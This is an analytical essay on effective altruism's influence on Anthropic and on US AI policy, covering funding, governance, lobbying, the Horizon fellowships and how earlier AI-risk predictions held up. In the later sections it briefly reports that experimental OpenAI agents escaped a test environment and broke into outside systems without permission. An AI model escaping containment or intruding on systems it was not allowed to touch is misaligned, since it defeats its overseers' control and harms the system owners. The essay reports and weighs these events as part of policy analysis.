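The movement's early funding of Anthropic is the easiest of its contributions to establish. Jaan Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried all invested early, and all three were major donors to AI safety. Anthropic announced a funding round of $580 million "for AI safety and research". If the $500 million from Bankman-Fried's company, FTX, all went into that round, it made up 86% of the total.

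Without these investors, Anthropic might have started much smaller. Before ChatGPT, few people would have put half a billion dollars into a company with no product whose founders talked about catastrophe. It is impossible to know whether ordinary investors would have done so instead, but within a year or so of that round Anthropic was planning to raise ten times as much as FTX had invested.

The early investors then quickly became less important. Mathews and Goldman reported a $2 billion round in January 2025 that valued Anthropic at $60 billion. By then, FTX's estate had sold its shares. By the flotation, the largest outside investors reportedly included venture capital firms, Amazon, Google and Microsoft. *Anthropic Branded Itself as the Ethical AI Company* (Tangermann, 2026), which Futurism published in November 2026, describes the company as "born out of the effective altruist movement".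 That fairly describes its early funding, but the founding team came from OpenAI, where Dario Amodei had led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

### The staff

Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community, and that many also came from effective altruism. Askell, for example, was the 67th person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge and wrote her doctoral thesis on how ethics should deal with infinite amounts of value, a favourite problem among longtermists.

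Nobody has published a count of effective altruists at Anthropic, and the company has grown so much that its early staff are a poor guide to its current staff. Nolan put the headcount at more than 5,000 in November 2026. Fore (2026) had put it at more than 2,500 in August, but that figure was probably old, since the company is unlikely to have doubled in three months. At 5,000, Anthropic employs more than twice as many people as answered the effective altruism movement's 2024 survey, so it must have hired many people with no connection to the movement.

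One employee gave a sensible description of Anthropic on the movement's forum in 2025. The employee identified as an effective altruist, knew many colleagues who did too, and thought the company was "vastly more EA-flavored" than almost any other large company but far less so than the movement's own organisations. The employee also thought Levy's quotations gave a misleading picture. One insider's impression can't replace a survey, but the employee acknowledged a link that the company's president had played down.

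Money may now be changing the staff more than ideas are. Fore reported that company leaders worried about AI workers putting money ahead of the mission. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) reports that employees' holdings averaged $59 million at the first trading price on 19 November. Early staff surely own far more than recent recruits.

### Decisions an ordinary company might not make

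A company's founders, investors and staff can all come from a movement without the movement affecting what the company does. Anthropic's decisions are therefore better evidence of effective altruism's influence than its people's backgrounds are, provided that an ordinary company would have decided differently.

The most convincing example is Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back Claude, which it had built before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic could perhaps have won the consumer market, but Dario Amodei told The New Yorker that he expected a "crazy" race and didn't want to be the one to start it. Anthropic released Claude in the spring of 2023, after ChatGPT had gained 100 million users in two months. Amodei gave this explanation after the event, and caution about an erratic product would have led to the same delay. But Anthropic risked losing an enormous amount of money by waiting,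 and many AI safety researchers would have advised it to avoid a race.

Anthropic also has a "model welfare lead", who considers whether AI systems might have interests that deserve protection. Few people outside effective altruism and related circles worried about this when the company created the job. The job is a stronger sign of the movement's influence than a safety team, which a company could want simply to avoid lawsuits.

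Two decisions from 2025 and 2026 won Anthropic more praise but are weaker evidence that it is an effective altruist company. It refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, which put a $200 million deal at risk. D'Ancona, who is hostile to the company, reports that the dispute helped Claude reach the top of the app rankings. Tangermann adds that the Pentagon still relied heavily on Anthropic's technology in its war on Iran. In April 2026 Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public because the model might find and exploit flaws in widely used software. Neither decision requires a belief in effective altruism, since many people oppose surveillance or would avoid giving criminals a hacking tool.

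Karnofsky's work on the company's safety rules is harder to interpret. After he stopped running Open Philanthropy, he became a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, where Open Philanthropy said he would study warning signs of dangerous AI abilities. At Anthropic he works on the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of powerful models, and reports to Kaplan. According to a hostile Chinese feature, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), the 2023 policy contained a firm promise not to train or release models that could cause catastrophe, but a later version dropped it, and Karnofsky acknowledged pushing for the change.

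Karnofsky, speaking for himself, had said in an interview that he would stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed signs that it would. If nobody could tell, his decision would depend on whether a pause would persuade governments and rival companies to act, or whether they would laugh and carry on. On that view, Anthropic could lose its influence by keeping a fixed promise to stop, without making anyone safer. An effective altruist could sincerely reach this conclusion by weighing the expected results, but a company that just wanted to keep selling models would welcome it too, so the change shows little about which motive prevailed.

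Anthropic's governance is also unusual. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body outside the ordinary shareholders that is meant to protect the company's mission. In early 2025 it had three members:

- Zach Robinson, then head of the Centre for Effective Altruism
- Neil Buddy Shah, a former managing director of GiveWell
- Kanika Bahl, head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell had long funded

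Robinson's tie to effective altruism is beyond dispute. Bahl's is much looser, because she worked in global health before the movement existed and receiving a grant doesn't make her a member.

According to 虎嗅网's account of the prospectus, the founders' 50.1% of the votes comes from a single special share held by a company that the seven of them control. Tangermann's claim that the trust was created to give the founders controlling votes confuses the trust with this arrangement. The trust can in principle delay or stop a model's release, but Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute doubted that it would restrain Anthropic much after the company went public, because the trustees have no say in daily decisions.

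Tangermann also expects Anthropic to answer to its shareholders "first and foremost". But the outside shareholders have 49.9% of the votes, so even together they can't outvote the founders on an ordinary resolution. They can put pressure on the founders by selling their shares, because a falling price would hurt staff and make it harder to raise money. Still, the founders have more freedom to resist that pressure than the leaders of most public companies.

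### Would an effective altruist work there?

Lewis-Kraus thought the phrase "doomer cult" a little unfair to Anthropic, because "no orthodox effective altruist" would work at a company that pushed AI's abilities forward. Three months earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had published *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), a long explanation of why he was about to join the company. He had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, where he led the team that examined its main beliefs about AI. At Anthropic, he wrote, he would help design Claude's character. According to Forethought's *Joe Carlsmith*, he now works on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave.

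Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he thinks that AI has at least a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's future and that Anthropic could contribute to it. He also thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building AI far more capable than people, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

Carlsmith's case for joining Anthropic begins with the company's overall effect. It does harm by intensifying the AI race, but a leading developer can also study the most advanced models, show the public when they behave dangerously, and support regulation with the credibility of an insider. Carlsmith thinks these benefits probably outweigh the harm, and he likes the industry less when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this comparison depends on what Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing.

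He then argues that he also had to judge his own job separately from the company's overall effect, because a company could do more harm than good while one of its employees did more good than harm. The best objection to that job is that the worst disasters would come from AI that ignores its instructions, in which case writing better instructions achieves little. Carlsmith gives this some weight but thinks the work is worth trying. He also worried that a salary, shares and like-minded colleagues might distort his views, and that Anthropic was already absorbing too much of the field's talent.

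Readers pressed Carlsmith hardest on the Anthropic shares. A shareholder who helps decide whether Claude is safe would lose money by deciding that it isn't. Carlsmith agreed that this was a conflict of interest. He decided to accept the shares for the time being, partly to donate and partly for his and his family's security, and said he might give them up later. His openness helps readers judge him, but it doesn't remove the incentive.

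Carlsmith is a strong counterexample to Lewis-Kraus's claim. He came from the movement's largest funder and made his decision by its usual method, comparing the likely results of his options. Lewis-Kraus's own article includes two more counterexamples: Hubinger, with his T-shirt, and Karnofsky, whom Lewis-Kraus calls "an icon of the movement". Hao reports that the movement's forums encouraged people to take jobs at leading AI companies to influence them from inside. Lewis-Kraus could reply that such people aren't orthodox, but that would make his claim true by definition. He would have been right to say that members of the movement disagree about such jobs. One forum member wanted the movement to ban Anthropic from its conferences and stop 80,000 Hours from advertising the company's vacancies.

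### The flotation and the split

Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Daniela Amodei joked from the stage that many people had called the company weird, and said its "safety-first" culture set it apart. The shares opened at $111.50, which valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion, less than six years after its founders left OpenAI. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

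On the same day, more than 100 people protested outside its San Francisco headquarters. They wanted a ban on "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build more powerful AI systems without human direction. One speaker was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who co-founded an organisation that sets safety standards, told Nolan that many researchers he knew thought Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed".

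Some knowledgeable people now fear Anthropic because they expect it to succeed, though a hundred protesters and one man's acquaintances can't show what most AI safety researchers think. Some of the anger is about trust. One critic on the movement's forum argues that Anthropic's leaders let early investors and staff believe the company would release only second-best models. It later released models that it promoted as the most advanced. The critic describes an impression, not a written commitment, but that impression would explain why former allies feel more betrayed by Anthropic than by companies that promised less.

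An Anthropic spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained true to its vision and wanted a "race to the top on safety", in which it would prove that careful companies can succeed and so make rivals compete to be safe. Ben Mann, whom Roose called a co-founder, described much the same strategy to Roose in 2023, so the stated strategy has barely changed in three years.

Just before the flotation, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a person's opinion of the company should depend on how hard they think AI safety is. Two people can therefore agree on everything Anthropic has done and still disagree about whether it should exist. In his view, if competent people who care about the problem can solve it, Anthropic looks good but needs to fix some mistakes. If the problem is much harder, being the most careful company in the race is not enough.

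### Two opposite charges

In the week of Anthropic's IPO, critics accused effective altruism both of serving the company and of gaining money and power from it. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement was too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI to lead the resistance to them. A day later, Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complained that Wall Street was making effective altruists rich. Fortune (2025) had reported that American officials were already attacking the movement's lobby, so Shultz's charge was also politically useful.

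Shultz counts employees who are openly effective altruists, those who are "hiding in plain sight" and those who are merely curious about the movement. This test is too loose to rule anyone out, because a person who denies belonging can be put in the second group. Robinson's seat on the trust and Karnofsky's job are better evidence of the movement's influence. But neither post shows that its holder takes orders from the movement's organisations, and no published document shows those organisations directing a decision at Anthropic.

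The evidence for Williams's charge is mainly financial. Many effective altruists expect Anthropic's founders and staff to become the movement's largest donors. In 2025, long before the flotation raised the value of Anthropic's shares, one forum member estimated that people aligned with the movement held $5 billion to $30 billion or more of them. Another warned that this gave the movement a conflict of interest. Its organisations might treat Anthropic leniently or favour policies that hurt OpenAI, the member argued, and outsiders would have reason to suspect them even when their advice was sound.

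The conflict of interest exists whether or not anyone has given in to it yet. Capture does not seem complete, since some of Anthropic's fiercest critics are effective altruists, and members demand a boycott on the same forum where its employees defend it. Still, the movement now depends more on Anthropic than Anthropic depends on the movement. In 2021 and 2022, Anthropic needed the movement's money and recruits. By November 2026, it could get both almost anywhere, while charities linked to the movement were waiting to see what Anthropic's shareholders would give them.

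## Washington: fellowships, campaigns and the charge of capture

Effective altruism's donors also spent money on politics, and from 2023 critics accused them of capturing American AI policy. Capture usually means officials serve the interests of the industry they regulate instead of the public's. The movement's first big political effort, in 2022, failed and had little to do with AI.

### Carrick Flynn's campaign

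Carrick Flynn, who had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, ran in 2022 for the Democratic nomination in a new congressional district in Oregon. He grew up in the state but had voted in only two of the past 30 elections. His platform stressed economic growth and preparing for pandemics. In *The best $5,800 I've ever donated (to pandemic prevention)*, ASB (2022) asked effective altruists to support him. ASB led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on pandemics but wrote in a personal capacity. The $5,800 was the most one person could legally give the campaign.

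That cap was almost irrelevant because political committees called super PACs may spend without limit if they don't coordinate with a candidate. Protect Our Future, which Bankman-Fried mostly financed, spent $11.4 million on Flynn, a record for one committee in a House primary, according to Willamette Week's *Three Political Action Committees Supporting Democratic Candidate Carrick Flynn Are All Backed* (2022). The article also traced the funding of a second committee, Justice Unites Us, which said it supported Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders in politics. Its only spending at that point was $846,000 for Flynn, who is white. Because it began spending in April, it didn't have to name its donor until after the vote. It then named a health care group that knew nothing about the donation, blamed a "typo" when the newspaper asked, and finally named Protect Our Future.

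Opponents accused Flynn of improper contact with Protect Our Future. Michigan Public (2022) quoted him as saying "There's no relationship", and the committee also denied the accusation. The disclosure records don't show that Flynn and the committee planned anything together, but they do show that Oregonians voted without knowing who had paid for some of the campaign.

Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, beat Flynn and seven others (Stites and Brynelson, 2022, *Andrea Salinas wins Democratic primary for new Oregon congressional district*). Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022) put the spending for Flynn at $14 million, or more than $1,200 a vote. Based on his final count of 13,052 votes, half of Salinas's, the figure is about $1,070.

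MIT Technology Review opened its October 2022 feature with the race and called Flynn the movement's first political candidate. It concluded that effective altruists might fail to connect with voters worried about housing and food. But Flynn had also made ordinary mistakes, such as never trying to meet the mayor of the district's largest city. Bankman-Fried gave $24 million in all to candidates who supported pandemic prevention, and the feature doesn't report how the other candidates did.

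In *Going Infinite*, Lewis uses the campaign to show how strongly Bankman-Fried's projects attracted young effective altruists such as Avital Balwit, who managed it. Lewis also records Bankman-Fried's stranger political ideas. *Did Michael Lewis get sucked in by Sam Bankman-Fried?* (Ledbetter, 2023) recounts a flight to Washington on which Bankman-Fried said he had looked into whether he could legally pay Donald Trump not to run in 2024. *Book Review*, a LessWrong essay on Lewis's book, still credits Bankman-Fried with noticing that rich people spend less on politics than would serve their own purposes.

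Effective altruists drew conflicting lessons from the defeat. Daniel Eth, a researcher at Flynn's old institute, wrote in *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s congressional bid* that the lessons might be worth more than the race had cost. Some of Flynn's supporters had argued that even a chance below 1% of passing the White House's pandemic plan justified the effort, because the plan could save millions of lives. *EA shouldn’t try to exercise direct political power* rejected that argument and recommended influencing politicians already in office.

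### How the Horizon fellowships work

By then Open Philanthropy was already paying for experts to work in government. In *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in Politico on 13 October 2023, Brendan Bordelon reported that it was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through a nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

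Horizon chooses people who know about AI, biotechnology or other new technologies and trains them in policy. It then helps each find a host, such as a senator's office or a federal department. The fellow works there full-time for one or two years while Horizon pays a salary of $78,000 to more than $190,000, according to a job advertisement on a Rutgers careers site. The host directs the work and can hire the fellow afterwards. The 1970 Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows nonprofits to pay for government staff in this way.

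Hosts accept the fellows because they have few experts of their own. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* presented Horizon as an answer to that shortage. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told Bordelon he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary. They were still needed in 2026, when Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* proposed that Congress build its own expertise and rely less on fellows and industry briefings.

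Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first fellows in 2022. Its spokesperson, Mike Levine, would not tell Bordelon how much it had spent since. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original sum. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of a congressional ethics office, told Bordelon there should be "full disclosure" of who was behind the fellows. The size of the 2023 funding makes his request look reasonable.

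### What Politico alleged

The critics Bordelon cited feared that the fellows would shift Congress's attention from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy to the danger of extinction. They also feared that a licensing system for advanced AI would protect OpenAI and Anthropic from competitors. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said only a few companies could cope with such a system. Levine replied that rules for the most powerful models would burden the richest companies and leave small ones alone.

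Either could be right, depending on who needs a licence. A licence costing $10 million a year would take 1% of a $1 billion budget but 20% of a $50 million one. An exemption for small companies would spare them that cost only until they grew large enough to compete. The supposed winners also disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman had urged Congress to adopt it, while Jack Clark of Anthropic opposed it because it "looks like picking winners".

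Documents support much of what Bordelon wrote about the fellowships themselves. Horizon's website listed fellows in the offices of three senators who were leading work on AI legislation, and in the office of Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing bill. An Open Philanthropy page said fellows would help with "drafting legislation". Photographs show at least two fellows at a closed Senate forum on AI.

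Another document casts some doubt on the two organisations' claim that they didn't screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risks. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy wrote that the programme would consider people who shared its interest in "global catastrophic risks". It also said it valued ideological diversity and expected no particular worldview, so the shared interest was a preference rather than a loyalty test.

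Bordelon mostly inferred the fellows' influence on legislation, and the headline claim that these advisers "took over Washington" needed much stronger evidence. He did not identify any clause that a fellow had written or changed. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI, was working on the licensing bill. Senator Todd Young's office said its fellow had little to do with AI, and a Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow had mostly worked on a semiconductor and science law.

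Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight objected on principle to fellows working on subjects in which their funders have policy interests, whatever the fellows do there. This is a sound rule, but it would also apply to many others. In December 2023, Bordelon also reported that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were helping to pay AI staff in Congress through a science nonprofit (*Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants*).

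Effective altruists disagreed about the first article. In the forum thread *Politico article on Open Phil, Horizon Fellowship and EA*, the person who posted the article complained of its hints about "shadowy tendrils". But one commenter thought the movement needed to discuss its strategy of working inside AI companies. The commenter cited the activist Holly Elmore, who had written that many of the movement's institutions would not fund public campaigns for a pause in AI because they might lose influence.

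### RAND and Biden's executive order

Bordelon's first article described an April 2023 email from Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at the RAND Corporation, a large think tank. Alstott used it to send a licensing proposal to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations set up by the founder of eBay. He said that about 40 congressional staff from both parties had received the proposal, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the proposal had not been final.

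RAND received $5.5 million from Open Philanthropy that month for work on AI risks, and $10 million in May for work on biosecurity. RAND said no funder could influence its conclusions. The email shows that a researcher at an organisation Open Philanthropy funded was promoting licensing in Congress, but not that the funder asked for this. Alstott wasn't one of the Horizon fellows.

In December Bordelon reported that RAND had helped write President Biden's executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. This is the best-supported claim of influence in the series. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had told staff days before the signing that their analysis had informed the order. Bordelon also obtained a recording of a RAND meeting at which employees expressed concern about its AI work. Bordelon acknowledged in a Politico newsletter interview, *The billionaire bucks shaping AI policy* (2023), that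 moves straight from the White House to a think tank, like Matheny's and Alstott's, were not necessarily uncommon.

Others then made the claim more strongly. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) described the order as "heavily influenced by effective altruism". In a September 2024 letter to Matheny, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz wrote of RAND's "outsized role". Much of his case relies on Politico, so the letter is not independent confirmation. More usefully, Cruz found in the order all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel six weeks before it was issued. One would expect this overlap if RAND had supplied drafts, though other experts may have wanted some of the same things.

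In his letter, Cruz also wrongly calls Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies. Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna.

Cruz pursued the subject in two other inquiries, both announced by the Senate Commerce Committee. *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries of Biden Admin* (2024) says he asked four agencies for records of outside staff working on the order. *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) says he asked the Justice Department whether the British-based Centre for the Governance of AI should have registered as a foreign agent. Both documents raise fair questions about disclosure, but neither request establishes wrongdoing.

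### What the network wanted and what it got

If the network had captured policy, the rules its members wanted should have passed and lasted.

| Policy | Connection with the network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Licences for advanced AI | Alstott and Matheny promoted them | Senators proposed them in 2023, but they did not become law |
| Reports on the training and safety of powerful models | RAND helped with Biden's order | Biden adopted them in 2023, and Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
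| Limits on chip exports to China | A White House adviser from a think tank that Open Philanthropy funded helped to design them | Biden adopted them, and the Trump administration rescinded one of the rules |
| Priority for American chip buyers | The sponsoring senator had hosted a Horizon fellow | The Senate put it in a 2025 defence bill, but the final law left it out |

The network achieved the most through its allies in Biden's White House, and less in Congress, where the fellows worked. The next president undid much of what those allies had achieved, which is compatible with considerable influence in 2022 and 2023 but hard to reconcile with lasting control. Biden's executive order on AI also had sections on civil rights, privacy and workers, which counts against the fear that talk of catastrophe would displace these subjects.

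The chip limits show how hard it is to separate a donor's influence from an expert's own opinion. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) used government records to show that Matheny, then at the White House, recruited Benjamin Buchanan from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank that had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary, but the government reimbursed the university every month. Buchanan said that he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff".

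Critics point out that Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged Trump to keep the limits. But Anthropic was raising its first $124 million when Buchanan entered government, and many national security experts wanted the limits for their own reasons. The article itself acknowledges that donors often support people who already agree with them.

It is also unclear whether Senator Jim Banks's Horizon fellow worked on the bill on chip buyers, as his office did not tell the Washington Examiner. By then, Horizon had placed fellows with nine Republican and six Democratic offices, and some fellows had published essays against the movement's more apocalyptic arguments.

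Events may also have done more than fellows to persuade officials. According to a 2026 press item on the website of Encode, an advocacy group, the Trump White House considered requiring government approval before companies released AI models. Kevin Hassett, a Trump adviser, compared the idea to drug approval. At the time, the White House was discussing the cybersecurity threat from Anthropic's Mythos with technology companies. An administration hostile to effective altruism was considering something close to the licensing that Alstott had promoted.

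### The attacks of 2026

David Sacks's 2025 attack on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" was an early sign of that hostility. By September 2026, Nolan and Forlini found that officials who rarely agreed on AI were united against the movement. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused it of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to force the military into submission. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

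Hegseth's complaint makes most sense as a response to Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude. One can reasonably argue that elected governments, not private companies, should decide how to defend a country. But that argument applies to any supplier that restricts the use of its products on moral grounds, and it doesn't depend on the movement's philosophy.

Nolan and Forlini thought the officials were trying to discredit fears about AI before Congress passed laws based on them. The administration worried about losing ground to China and about a fall in AI shares. Fortune suggested that the attacks were failing, citing a Politico poll that found 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. One poll can't show that opinion had changed, let alone that the attacks had changed it.

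By then both sides had political committees. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that super PACs backed by Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in technology were accusing "doomers" of promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. On the other side, Anthropic was the main funder of Public First, a nonprofit that supplied most of the Jobs and Democracy PAC's money. Anthropic had commercial interests as well as friends among effective altruists, so its donations are poor evidence of what the movement wanted.

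The industry also had plenty of access. Axios' *AI+ Government* reported that AI companies were steadily spending more on lobbying, and that OpenAI no longer supported broad regulation. Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) counted only one scientist on Trump's science advisory council, which Sacks co-chaired. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, June 2026) reported that an industry nonprofit had flown a dozen congressional aides to Texas, where they met executives and lobbyists from companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. If the salaries Horizon pays amount to capture, this trip is at least as worrying.

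### The Stanford Review's slowdown campaign

Wang (2026) made a more specific accusation in *INVESTIGATION*, published on 29 October 2026 in the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper. Wang alleged a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown in AI. On 21 July, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face had disclosed that experimental OpenAI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems. Two days later, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on AI safety. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of American AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter calling for a slowdown. According to Wang, effective altruists exploited the incident, the letter and Jacob Coxon's later resignation from Anthropic.

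Wang treats shared funding, shared belief and coordination as the same thing, though each needs its own evidence. Grant records or payrolls can prove shared funding. Proving shared belief requires statements from the people concerned, preferably from before they took the money. To prove coordination, a reporter would need messages, shared drafts, or witnesses to an agreement about who would do what.

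There is some evidence of shared funding. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, supported the letter, and Encode listed the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its donors. The other financial links are weaker. Page Hedley of Guidelight had been a director at Longview Philanthropy, which had taken money from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, but he joined in 2024, more than a year after that fund collapsed.

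Hedley's record is better evidence of shared belief, since he had used the movement's forum since 2015 and spoken at one of its conferences. Wang's evidence about his colleague Steven Adler is weaker. Adler had donated to the Jobs and Democracy PAC and worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, whose enthusiasm for technological progress makes it an unlikely place to prepare for a campaign to slow AI down. This kind of reasoning can link almost anyone to the movement. Peter Thiel, for example, co-founded the Stanford Review and was once the lead donor to Yudkowsky's institute, but that does not make the newspaper part of the AI safety movement.

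Wang is right that some people wanted a slowdown before the July incident. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July that an essay was calling for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. This shows that they already had a position, as most campaigners do, and campaigners use news that seems to support theirs. The essay also makes it less likely that they invented the demand in response to the incident, which OpenAI itself had disclosed.

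Collecting 1,300 signatures certainly took coordination, and the letter openly named the two groups that had helped. But there is no proof that the letter, the bills and Coxon's resignation belonged to a single plan. Wang notes that Anthropic ranked first or second among donors to the two bills' sponsors, Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu. The donations could have helped Anthropic get a hearing, but AI companies have good reason to donate to politicians who write AI laws, whatever those politicians intend to do. Messages between the sponsors and the letter's organisers from before 28 July would be much stronger evidence of a plan than donations or old forum accounts.

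## What the accounts predicted about AI and about the movement

The officials who attacked effective altruism in 2026 were trying to discredit a fear of dangerous AI that many voters had come to share. A few years earlier, reporters had mostly described that fear as one of the movement's oddities. Some implied that dangerous AI was too remote to deserve money or attention, and others suggested that effective altruism was finished.

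### AI as science fiction

In October 2022, MIT Technology Review treated AI catastrophe as science fiction. Fourteen months later, Quillette suggested that efforts to prevent one might be "an exalted waste of time and money". It quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who saw no point in paying theorists to "fret about how we're all going to be turned into paperclips".

ChatGPT came out a few weeks after the first of these articles. By 2026 the AI companies were reporting dangers from their own systems. In April, Anthropic thought Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to release, and in July OpenAI disclosed that its experimental agents had escaped and carried out break-ins. Nobody can reasonably call these dangers science fiction, though they fell far short of extinction.

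In 2023, Paul Edwards predicted that AI would not take over the computers it needed to end humanity, because humans would stay in the loop for decades. His prediction has held so far, but in the July incident, three years after he made it, OpenAI's agents acted without any human's permission.

Critics who called AI risk a distraction were also predicting that talk of extinction would crowd out concern about bias, privacy and jobs. The contents of President Biden's order on AI and the Tarbell fellows' choice of subjects both count against that prediction. Public interest in AI grew so fast after ChatGPT that the two sets of worries probably competed less for attention.

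Quillette joked that longtermists in the 19th century would have worried about the future implications of steam power. They would have had good reason to worry, because burning coal for steam engines helped to start global warming. A better objection to longtermism is that they would have had very little idea what to do about it.

Pinker gave Quillette a more careful argument, that if ten things can happen tomorrow and each can lead to ten more, confidence in any particular scenario should soon become tiny. After three steps there are 1,000 paths, and if all are equally likely, each has a 0.1% chance. This is a good reason to doubt a detailed story about paper clips, but a poor reason to doubt a broad outcome, because many paths can lead to it. If 300 of the 1,000 paths end in very powerful AI, the chance of very powerful AI is 30%.

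### Arriving soon and causing extinction

Most of these articles did not distinguish the claim that AI would become very powerful within a few decades from the claim that it might then kill everyone.

In 2016, Karnofsky added a timeframe to the first claim, giving at least a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive within 20 years. He meant AI that would change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Quillette said that such numbers created an illusion of precision, but they also make the forecast testable. Suppose a sceptic had said 1%. If transformative AI arrives by 2036, Karnofsky gave that outcome ten times the probability that the sceptic did (10% against 1%). If it doesn't, the sceptic gave that outcome only 1.1 times the probability that Karnofsky did (99% against 90%). Karnofsky therefore had much more to gain from the test than to lose, as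 does anyone who gives a modest probability to an event that others dismiss.

The deadline is ten years away, but progress since 2016 makes the 10% estimate look too cautious. Even people inside the movement were surprised. One forum user, who had once thought 2047 absurdly early for human-level AI, conceded in 2026 that the AI safety community had been right about progress and, if anything, had underestimated its speed.

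The second claim is much harder to judge. Quillette cited a 2022 survey in which the median AI expert gave a 10% chance that human failure to control advanced AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. It objected that GiveWell would never accept a survey of opinions as evidence that a charity worked. That is true, but GiveWell can use trials of malaria nets, and the risk of extinction can't be tested that way. The survey is reasonable evidence that informed people were worried, but weak evidence that 10% is the right number.

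Warnings have since become louder but not much more precise. Nolan and Forlini reported that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei both gave loud warnings in September 2026, and that Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown. Anthropic's prospectus mentioned "existential risks" two months later, although companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of. Joe Carlsmith's estimate of at least 10% is better evidence of sincere belief, because he gave it while explaining why he was joining Anthropic, when it was inconvenient to admit.

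The incidents of 2026 don't settle the question either. They show that AI agents can do serious things their developers did not want, but not whether developers will fix such faults before the systems become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe.

Progress in AI should still have changed sceptics' estimates of the total risk, which is the chance of very powerful AI multiplied by the chance that such AI causes a catastrophe. Suppose a reader in 2015 put both at 10%, for a total of 1%. If the reader now thinks very powerful AI is nearly certain, the total rises to about 10%, even if the reader has learned nothing about whether people could control it. Writers who dismissed the danger because they thought the technology was far away therefore have good reason to reconsider, much more than those who expected people to keep powerful AI under control.

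### Whether the worriers deserve the credit

Dylan Matthews is the clearest example of a journalist who changed his mind. He went to the movement's 2015 conference expecting to hear about bed nets and cage-free eggs, but the main panel had Nick Bostrom, Elon Musk, Nate Soares and the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussing AI. Matthews wrote in Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that didn't exist would distract a movement that could do great good for the poor. By August 2022 he accepted that AI was dangerous but not the proposed remedies. In 2026, after leaving journalism to work for Coefficient Giving, he said he had plainly been wrong.

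Matthews now argues that the people who worried early about AI have been right so often that others should take their stranger predictions seriously. In 2015 he assumed that if AI mattered so much, computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it, but they turned out to be forecasting badly or not trying to forecast. Meanwhile, people he had met at the conference staked their careers on AI. Christopher Olah helped to found interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, and then co-founded Anthropic. Buck Shlegeris, then a programmer at PayPal, founded Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Matthews also credits two forecasters from these circles, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, whose predictions for 2025 were very accurate except that they underestimated the AI companies' revenue.

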